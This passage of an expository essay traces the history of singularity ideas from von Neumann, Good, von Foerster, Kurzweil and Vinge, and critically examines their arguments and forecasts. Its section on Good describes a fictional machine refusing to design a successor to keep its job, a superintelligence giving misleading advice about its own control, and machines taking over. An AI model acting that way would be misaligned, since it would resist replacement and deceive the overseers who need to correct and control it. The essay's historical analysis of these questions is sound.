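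The description can also include another device, which every descendant will then build. An accidental change in that part of the description is passed on like a mutation in a gene. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted machines that could do useful work besides reproducing, and whose work could become more complex as they evolved.

Von Neumann concluded that complexity has a critical size. Below it, a machine can build only simpler machines, but above it, a machine can build others at least as complex as itself, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". If each generation is 10 per cent less complex than the last, the tenth has about 35 per cent of the original machine's complexity. If each is 10 per cent more complex, the tenth is about 2.6 times as complex as the original. He guessed that with a dozen or two kinds of simple parts, the critical number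 of parts would be in the millions.

The construction is good evidence against the belief that a machine must always be more complicated than what it makes, but much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. Von Neumann thought of a machine's complexity as how involved its tasks could be, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to define or measure it. His theory also shows only that offspring can be more complex than their parents. In evolution, improvement comes from chance changes, most of which are useless or harmful, and the survival of the few that help. No machine in his theory works out a better design for its successor, and the "singularity" remark that Ulam reported does not refer to machines that do.

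### Good's lizard and baby Newton

I. J. Good added the idea that a machine could itself design machines. During the war he had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid down the basic principles of computing. Good and Ashby both belonged to the Ratio Club, a small dining club founded in London in 1949 where British scientists, including Turing, discussed cybernetics. Good's 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines lists Ashby's *Design for a Brain* among its references. Good therefore knew Ashby and his work, but this doesn't show that he got the idea of an intelligence explosion from him. He cites his own 1951 book review as an early source for the idea.

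In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good attacked the cliché that a computer does only what people program it to do. By then, computers had proved some elementary theorems better than their programmers would have. One computer proved that a triangle AOB with equal sides OA and OB also has equal angles at its base. The usual proof draws an extra line down the middle, but the computer compared the triangle with its mirror image, BOA, and found that the two match.

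Good argued that the main problem in creating a machine of genius was to build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. After the lizard machine, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the cost, and a "baby Newton" or better for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning progress far faster than any science had ever seen.

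Evolutionary time is a doubtful measure of engineering difficulty, and the lizard argument depends on it. Most of those billions of years may have gone into things engineers can skip, and the hardest part to copy may have evolved in the last million.

Good guessed that "all this" would happen in 1978. He also considered that machines might have a ceiling. They would then be "fantastically useful" for finding information, and would quickly translate languages and write music and poetry, but most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. In that case he hoped specially bred human geniuses would bring about an explosion, and thought they might even find a way to raise the ceiling. He thought there was probably no ceiling, but in a footnote he gave a reason to expect one. A brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise and turn out "mentally unbalanced",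 just as a firm or a country can grow too large.

### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the explosion into a few lines. Spelled out, with a step that Good takes for granted, the argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
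2. People can build such a machine.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design machines better than any person can.
5. It can design a machine better than itself, which can design a better one still, and the improvements do not dwindle away.
6. An intelligence explosion therefore follows, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

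The fifth step is the weakest, though its first half is plausible. A machine that is better at design than the people who designed it can probably improve on itself at least a little. But one improvement does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and its successor scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, no machine will ever score above 120. If each machine is instead 10 per cent better than the last, the tenth successor will score about 259. Good's definition does not determine which of these will happen, although he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

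*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) lists several obstacles to an intelligence explosion, including diminishing returns, limits on intelligence itself, and designs that no small change can improve. Hutter also distinguishes an explosion of speed from one of intelligence, while Good's word "better" covers both. A machine that runs the same program a thousand times faster will finish its work sooner, but it may not be able to solve anything new.

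Good's second step was to forecast that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did. He based his confidence partly on cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because people could make human brains more easily in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that at double the cost it could probably be made ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for this, and his own remark about brains that are too large to organise counts against it.

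Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to rely on a very large artificial neural network, because the brain has billions of neurons working at once. Tiny radio transmitters might connect the network's parts. People would teach the machine much as they teach a child, by rewarding success and discouraging failure. It would have to handle ordinary language well, so that its teachers could instruct it quickly and it could later instruct them. Until such a machine existed, he expected the best results from people and machines working closely together, with the machine doing routine calculation and the person supplying imagination.

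Good compared the machine's value with that of the economist J. M. Keynes, whose worth to the world another economist had estimated at £100,000 million or more. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, which he called a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant.

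### "Docile enough"

Good's best-known conclusion is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Without docility that conclusion fails, but all six steps of the argument for an intelligence explosion still hold, because a machine that nobody controlled could still design its successors.

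Good assumed that people would not know how to control such a machine and would have to ask it. This is close to circular, because people can rely on the machine's advice about control only if it is already docile. A machine that was not docile could give them bad advice that they were not clever enough to see through. At about the same time, Wiener doubted that a slave could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. Good needed a machine far more intelligent than its owners that would still help them restrain it, and he did not explain how to build one.

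When Good did consider a machine with wishes of its own, he worried that it would hold up progress. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could be allowed to improve itself instead, for example by adding new equipment. In the 1962 essay he also worried that several machines might come into conflict, and thought there should eventually be only one, controlled by the United Nations. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

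Good's 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good later doubted this. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that he learned of the doubt after Good's death from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. When the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award in 1998, it asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy.

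In it Good recalled his opening sentence, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. He gave no new argument about the machines, which he still expected to surpass people, but he had lost confidence that rival countries would wait until they knew how to control them.

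## History as accelerating growth: von Foerster and Kurzweil

Good's intelligence explosion depended on a machine that nobody had built. Five years before he published the idea, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois described runaway growth in the human population that seemed to have been under way for two thousand years. Their equation reached infinity in November 2026. Ray Kurzweil later found a similar acceleration in the whole history of technology. Both von Foerster and Kurzweil treated the singularity as a date that people could calculate from historical data.

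### Why a larger population might grow faster

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete so hard for food and space that deaths catch up with births. Their numbers follow an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that levels off.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that human populations may behave differently from populations of flies because people can communicate. In their game-theory terms, flies play against one another, and one's gain is mostly another's loss. People can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player whose only opponent is nature. A larger coalition may be better at overcoming hazards and raising living standards, so growth per head could rise with population.

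Let N be the number of people and a the yearly growth per head, meaning births minus deaths for each person alive. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed

a = a₀N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. Total growth is growth per head times the number of heads, so

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The case k = 1 is the easiest to follow. A population twice as large then grows twice as fast per head, and four times as fast in total. A little calculus shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a₀, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount every year reaches zero at a definite date, and when 1/N reaches zero, N is infinite. The general solution is

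N = K/τ^k

where τ is the number of years left before that date and K is another constant, equal to (k/a₀)^k. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

Exponential growth never does this. If growth per head stays the same, every doubling takes equally long, and an infinite number of doublings would take forever. On the hyperbolic curve each doubling takes about half the time that remains. At the start of 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 34 years, the one after it 17, then 8, and so on. However many of these intervals one adds up, the total never passes 67 years. (One circulating copy of the paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but the authors' own formula, (1 − 2^(−1/k))τ, gives 0.50.)

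An exponential curve with the same population and growth rate as the hyperbola in 1960 reaches only about 7.5 billion by November 2026, when the hyperbola goes to infinity.

### The fit and the date

To test the idea, von Foerster and colleagues gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to be copied from one another. They then looked for the constants that made the squared errors as small as possible:

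K = 1.79 × 10¹¹
k = 0.990 ± 0.009
date = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years

The data lay within about 7 per cent of the curve on average. Since k was so close to 1, growth per head had been almost proportional to the number of people. The three Illinois researchers also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date using the same formula and the population figures of their day. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

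The formula does less well when run backwards. It gives a believable 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before any accepted date for the start of the universe. Von Foerster and colleagues joked about this and explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. The assumption that a larger coalition always speeds up growth might also stop holding at the other end of the curve.

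The exact day was partly a joke. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error is five and a half years either way. According to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), the *New York Times* reported at the time that von Foerster had picked a suitably ominous day within that margin. It was a Friday the thirteenth and also his birthday. *Time* (1960) reported that he did not really believe people would multiply to infinity, and the paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia.

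Von Foerster never dropped the pose in public. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* reports from von Foerster's archive that *Science* once sent him a reply it planned to print. He took it for criticism and wrote a withering rebuttal, then had to revise it quickly when he learned that the reply was a joke too.

### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

Demographers objected to the work. Letters to *Science* called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and critics pointed out that a population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. In 1962 Harold Dorn predicted that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026).

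Dorn was wrong about the timing. The table compares the curve at the start of each year with rounded figures for the real population.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2016 | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the doomsday equation predicted. Stuart Umpleby, an American cybernetician who tracked the forecast, published an article in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", as he records in *Papers on World Population*. The population fell below the predicted curve in about 1994, halfway to the doomsday date, and the gap then became absurd. During 2025 alone, the curve climbs from 96 billion to more than 200 billion.

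Growth had begun to slow long before the lines crossed. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts the peak in the yearly growth rate at about 2.3 per cent, in 1963. The curve's growth rate, k/τ, is only 1.55 per cent for that year. Real growth was therefore well ahead of the equation when it began to slow, and it took thirty years of slower growth to erase the lead. Someone who checked only the total population in 1987 would have thought the law still held, although the growth rate had been inconsistent with it for more than a decade.

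The doubling times show the departure from von Foerster's hyperbola even more clearly. Popular Science (2026) dates a world population of one billion to around 1800, two billion to 1927, four billion to 1974 and eight billion to 2022. Those doublings took about 127, 47 and 48 years, but the last would have taken 27 years on the hyperbola.

In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms (2010) added the data since 1960 and found that they no longer supported the model. He instead proposed curves that level off. When 13 November 2026 arrived, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

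### The population servo

Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a cybernetic remedy. They saw no need to wait for famine or disease to check growth, because people now controlled most of their surroundings and could control their numbers too. Their mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat" after the thermostat, would hold population steady by matching births to deaths. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, it had to work on births. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to little more than two children per family. They mentioned laws and heavy taxes on larger families as possible means. They considered the choice of population level secondary to the harder problem of keeping to any level.

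In Wiener's terms, this meant adding negative feedback to a loop that had only positive feedback. As with a thermostat, someone would have to choose the setting, and the paper is vague about who. MacEachern notes that it is also unclear whether the authors meant birth control or coercion, at a time when other writers were suggesting licences for childbirth.

The birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and no world authority set it. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev argues in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that people always had the regulator built in, since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children. This resembles a thermostat only loosely, because a thermostat measures the temperature of the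 room, whereas couples do not check the world's population before having a child. Their choices do not hold the population at a chosen level, and in many countries it may now fall.

Speakers at a conference in Vienna held to mark the date discussed whether a forecast of disaster can help to prevent it. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) cites acid rain and the ozone layer as cases where warnings led to action. The slowdown in population growth is a poor example of this, because the growth rate peaked within three years of the paper, and the demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that birth rates would probably have fallen even without the coercive policies that China and India adopted.

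### Why the curve fitted, and why it stopped

Spears traces the boom to falling death rates, especially among children. Sanitation, better food and an understanding of germs kept alive people who would once have died young. This gain is limited, because once nearly all children survive, there are few deaths left to prevent. Ediev agrees, and adds that there is a biological limit to how many children a woman can have. The growth rate could rise without limit only if birth rates kept rising or death rates kept falling forever, and neither is possible.

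But he does not think the fit was a coincidence. A larger population may have produced more knowledge, which improved survival and allowed the population to grow further. This loop could have operated for centuries even though it could not continue forever.

The economist Javier Birchenall took a similar view when he looked back at the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that he credits the hyperbola with being more accurate than the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. He considers the mathematics sound but thinks it was a mistake to treat a passing stage of history as a universal law. He calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the growth of the Neolithic would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He recommends the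 same caution with forecasts about technology and artificial intelligence, where rapid progress can be real and important without being the start of endless acceleration. Wiener had declined to apply his methods to society for much the same reason.

Researchers disagree about how long the hyperbola held. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population record from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was at first slow and exponential, with the population doubling about every 1,440 years, then gradually sped up, and became truly hyperbolic only around 1700. Ediev sees a very good fit from 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century. If either is right, the hyperbolic pattern lasted three or four centuries, rather than the twenty described in the 1960 paper.

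Yakovenko's hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, but he replaces the infinity with a population peak that year. The United Nations' 2024 projection, which Südostschweiz (2026) summarises, has the population rising to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly declining. Population data will make it easy to distinguish between the two forecasts within a decade or so.

### From people to inventions

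Von Foerster and colleagues said little about how a coalition speeds up growth. The American economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990" (1993). He assumed that every person has about the same chance of inventing something, and that every invention is available to everyone. A population twice as large therefore makes twice as many inventions, each of which helps twice as many people.

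Kremer combined this with the old idea of Thomas Malthus that population grows until most people have only just enough to live on. In such a world, better technology leads to more people and not to richer ones, so population keeps step with technology:

- technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people;
- the number of people rises at the same pace as technology, up to a constant factor;
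- the growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population.

The last line is the doomsday equation with k = 1. Unlike von Foerster and colleagues, Kremer allowed for people having fewer children once they grow rich. His model can therefore fit both the hyperbolic population growth of most of history and the slowdown that followed.

Kremer also had evidence independent of curve fitting. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people mean more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By about 1500, when sailors began to reconnect them, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. This fits Kremer's theory, but with so few regions, other causes could have produced the same pattern, such as differences in climate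 and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

In "Modeling the Human Trajectory" (2020), David Roodman, then an adviser at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modeled economic output instead of population. He fitted a growth equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Because the equation includes random shocks, it yields a range of possible histories. The median date at which output becomes infinite was 2047.

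Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite, since the earth's resources are finite. He took the result as a reason not to assume that steady growth is normal. His own data also count against the date, because the world economy has grown more slowly in recent decades than the fitted equation predicts. Kremer's mechanism implies such a slowdown if growth depends on inventors and population growth is no longer accelerating. The loop could restart if machines did the work of the missing inventors, which is why Roodman's curve interests people who study artificial intelligence.

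### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Ray Kurzweil argued that evolution, whether of living things or of technology, uses what it has made at one stage to make the next, so each stage goes faster than the one before. This feedback loop does not include population. People designed the first computers with pen and paper, for example, and used those computers to design better ones. Success also attracts money and talent, so in Kurzweil's view even the rate of exponential growth increases.

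Kurzweil acknowledges that no single technology improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off. As one approaches its limit, engineers come under pressure to find a successor. His main example is the amount of calculation that a thousand dollars buys. He traces its growth through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and it continued through every change.

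The essay's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. This follows from his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If the first decade counts double, the second four times and the tenth 1,024 times, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

If we count each decade at its starting rate, the total is half that. The figure is enormous but finite, and it depends entirely on the assumption, because nobody has a unit for measuring progress.

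*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains Kurzweil's two best-known dates. He expects a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029, and he sets the singularity in 2045. The later date comes from a calculation:

1. Imitating one human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
2. Ten billion brains therefore amount to 10²⁶.
3. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
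4. The world will then be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times as much.
5. The machine intelligence created in a single year will be a billion times greater than all human intelligence today.

Kurzweil says that growth in 2045 will still be finite, but too fast for unaided people to follow. Von Foerster's date is the point where his equation gives an infinite value, whereas Kurzweil's is the point where a rising curve passes a level that he considers large enough. Someone who thought a thousandfold advantage was enough would choose an earlier year than Kurzweil did.

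Errors in the calculation's numbers have little effect on the date it predicts. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, and Kurzweil has underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand, the date slips by only ten years. The fifth step is weaker because it treats calculations per second as if they were intelligence, and a fast computer is not a mind without the right program. Kurzweil expected brain scans to show engineers what that program should be.

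*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the law and both dates. Kurzweil still expects people to share in the growth of intelligence by merging with machines.

### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil also extends his law far beyond computers. He charts major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, plotting how long ago each happened against the time until the next. Both scales go up in powers of ten, and the points lie close to a straight line sloping down towards the present.

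However, such a line is easy to produce. Suppose a historian lists five events, from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gap after each event is nine tenths of its age, so the points form a straight line, whatever the events were. People remember recent history in more detail than ancient history, so their lists thin out towards the past. The technology writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that such a chart seems to converge on the present no matter when someone draws it.

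Kurzweil replied that he had not chosen the milestones himself but had taken them from fifteen lists by other people and institutions, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his case, but not Kelly's objection, because fifteen authors who all know more about the recent past will all list fewer events from earlier periods. Von Foerster's data are better in this respect because they count people, a unit that stays the same in every century.

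Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, had gathered many of those lists for his own research. He drew the opposite conclusion from them. In his view natural growth follows S-curves, and what looks like an exponential is only the early part of one. The two are hard to tell apart at first. Start both at 1, let the exponential double at each step, and give the S-curve a ceiling of 100:

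| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 128 |
| S-curve | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 56 |

After three doublings the difference is 7 per cent, which could easily go unnoticed in rough historical data. Modis found that an S-curve fit the milestones at least as well as an exponential. He placed the present near the middle of the S-curve, where change is fastest and about to slow.

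Kurzweil answers that his law already includes S-curves. When one technology levels off, another takes over, and the series as a whole keeps rising. He accepts that physics limits computation but thinks the limits are very far away. The history of computing supports him so far. Modis replies that a series of S-curves can itself belong to a larger S-curve, and four successful transitions between technologies cannot rule that out.

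Von Foerster and colleagues had relied on the same kind of reasoning in 1960. They observed that population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions in two thousand years, so they were confident that technology would keep up for at least three more generations. They were largely right about the technology, since food production did keep up. The curve failed because parents wanted fewer children, a change that could not have been predicted from the 24 estimates.

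## Vernor Vinge: superhuman minds and the limit of prediction

Vernor Vinge expected technology to produce minds more intelligent than any human, and he thought people would then be unable to predict what came next. Von Foerster and Kurzweil each found a singularity by extending a curve, while Vinge was more interested in who would do the inventing. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he taught mathematics at San Diego State University and left in 2000 to write fiction full-time. He first wrote about the singularity as a problem for science fiction.

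### From von Neumann's remark to *Marooned in Realtime*

Vinge knew of no earlier use of "singularity" for technical progress than John von Neumann's. In 1958, the year after von Neumann died, his friend Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to him in a mathematical journal. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing faster and faster. This seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he gave neither a date nor a mechanism for the singularity.

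Vinge thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, a transition he called as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge explained in 1998 that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity, where a smooth, simple model fails at a singularity and physicists need a more complicated one. He did not mean that anything would become infinite.

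Vinge wrote in *Omni* that the singularity already troubled some science-fiction writers, because it made it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. If superhuman minds arrive before starships, the starships' captains will be beyond a novelist's understanding.

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a sequel to *The Peace War* (1984), avoids the problem by leaving out the singularity. Its characters have sealed themselves in fields where time stands still, and they come out to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. They know the world before and after the disappearance, but they can only argue about whether people transcended their old form or died.

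### Four routes

Vinge wrote his fullest statement for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four ways it might happen:

- Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
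- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers may become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge considered the number of routes a further reason for confidence. This is sound only if the routes can fail separately. Suppose each of the four has a 30 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent if they are independent, but still 30 per cent if they all succeed or fail together. Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. In *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint with his additions from 2003, he noted that the fourth does too, indirectly.

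Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", in Engelbart's sense rather than Ashby's. He thought them much easier than artificial intelligence, because humans already have evolved solutions to the hardest problems. He supposed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He also thought that a direct link to the brain carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus.

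Vinge had hoped that amplifying people would be safer than building machines, but he ended up unsure. A few amplified individuals might form a "rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so he thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder.

### From natural selection to faster simulation

Vinge supported his claim that greater intelligence would speed up progress with an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world, where the failures die. People can test ideas in their heads, for example by imagining a thin branch breaking instead of climbing onto it. Vinge thought this lets humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Computers would run such simulations much faster still, and he expected the difference to be as great as the one between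 humans and other animals.

He also saw no reason why the new minds should not create still more intelligent ones in even less time. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and Vinge credited Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway". But he thought Good had ignored its most disturbing consequence, that a machine this intelligent would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

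A fast simulation is useful only if it is accurate, which was also a difficulty for Ashby's amplifier. Without a good model, people have to do experiments, and thinking faster does not speed up an experiment that depends on a slow process, such as a crop ripening. The philosopher Max More similarly objected in 1998 that very fast minds would still have to wait for experimental results and for slower people to cooperate.

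The American economist Robin Hanson questioned whether processing speed explains progress at all. He pointed out that, by economists' usual measures, progress accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years until about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster. Computers then became vastly faster, but the rate of progress did not increase much. This is good evidence against a simple link between speed and progress. It is weaker evidence about machines that replace the people who decide what to calculate, because twentieth-century computers did not do that.

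### The window from 2005 to 2030

Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. To avoid making a prediction whose date kept moving, Vinge gave a fixed range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." In 2003 he said he still found this range reasonable.

He based the window largely on the growth of computing power. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation had held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally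 believed, and that existing computers might be ten billion times too weak.

If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows a thousandfold in about 15 years and ten-billionfold in about 50. The first estimate gives 2007 and the second 2042, which is well outside Vinge's window. He also expected the software to be tricky, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after the hardware had become much more powerful than the brain.

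Vinge listed signs that people might notice before the singularity. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until it caused lasting unemployment. Radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. When he began writing, he could easily think of ideas that took decades to spread, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. In 1998 he added that the best research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers.

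Vinge was less definite about how long the change would take. In 2003 he described a "hard takeoff" as a transition to superhuman control within a few hundred hours, and a "soft takeoff" as one that takes decades or even more than a century. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he gave Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as an example of a soft takeoff, and said people might disagree about when such a transition began and ended. When asked to bet in September 1998, he put a very hard takeoff first and no singularity second.

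### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A mind with weak superhumanity thinks as a human does, only faster. Strong superhumanity is harder to describe, but it involves a different and better kind of mind. To show why speed is not enough, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in less than nine hours, but presumably would still gain no human insight. Vinge allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

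A fast human would achieve much more than a fast dog, because people can learn from books and build on each other's work. At the same speed, a scientist could do the thinking of a forty-year career in 21 minutes. But an ordinary scientist could still follow that work, given enough time, so the limit on prediction depends mainly on strong superhumanity. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind. He acknowledged in 1998 that the most conservative form of uploading, which means copying a mind from a brain to a computer, would produce only weak superhumanity.

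The dog example also places dogs, humans and superhuman minds on a single scale. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* instead proposes a nonlinear model, in which an artificial system may make errors and still have outstanding general intelligence, and an excellent IQ test score does not show that it has broad abilities. A machine could then surpass people in some respects and fall below them in others, with no single moment at which it became superhuman.

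### The best and worst of the post-human era

Vinge thought the post-human era could be "pretty bad" if nobody could prevent or confine the singularity. Human extinction was one possibility, but perhaps not the most frightening. Just as people use animals in many ways, superhuman minds might use minds at the human level. Some of these minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might resemble people but be so single-mindedly dedicated to their task that we would put them in a mental hospital. They might not have human bodies, but they could be the closest thing to humans left.

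In the best outcome Vinge could imagine, humans would become their own successors. Those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps even given the illusion of being masters of godlike slaves. People could live for as long as they could make the universe last. But he thought a mind that stayed at the same capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. To live much longer it would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling a vastly greater mind could have for the person it had once been.

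Vinge thought even this kindest future would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil. That frame assumes separate, unchanging minds that exchange information slowly, through speech and writing. Strongly superhuman minds would communicate much faster. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. If a mind borrowed money and split into two copies, and one copy merged with the lender, the ordinary rules about debt would not settle who owed what to whom.

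In a 1996 essay, "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", Vinge looked for models of life with weaker boundaries. Bacteria of many types pass genes to one another, so a losing strain may still contribute to later solutions. Corporations compete too, but few people die when one fails, and its knowledge can survive elsewhere. Vinge hoped that competition among superhuman minds would resemble this, with the losers continuing to take part. He admitted that such a world would still be frightening, because it would undermine the idea of a persistent self.

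Vinge's examples support a narrower conclusion than his claim about good and evil. Merging and splitting would upset the parts of ethics that assign debts, rights and blame to particular individuals, but would not make suffering acceptable, even if nobody could count the selves that were suffering. Vinge himself readily judged that a world of captive, single-minded workers would be bad.

Vinge expected some ethical ideas to survive the singularity. One was a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered from Good but could not find in print: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Under this rule, people should treat animals as they would want superhuman minds to treat people. Vinge called it a wonderful, paradoxical idea, though most of his friends did not believe it. A superior mind gains nothing obvious from being kind, but Vinge thought that if humans managed to follow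 the rule, that would be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is.

### Hanson's symposium on the unknowable

Vinge claimed that greater-than-human intelligence will make progress much faster and that we cannot predict what will happen after it arrives. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines a singularity only as a rapid increase in intelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Because this definition doesn't require unpredictability, a singularity in his sense could lead to a world that people had foreseen quite well.

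In 1998 Hanson organised an online symposium on Vinge's idea. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people, 13 of whom sent comments. Vinge replied, and anyone could then join two weeks of discussion on a mailing list. The most frequent objection was to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas he was used to people doubting that a machine could equal a human.

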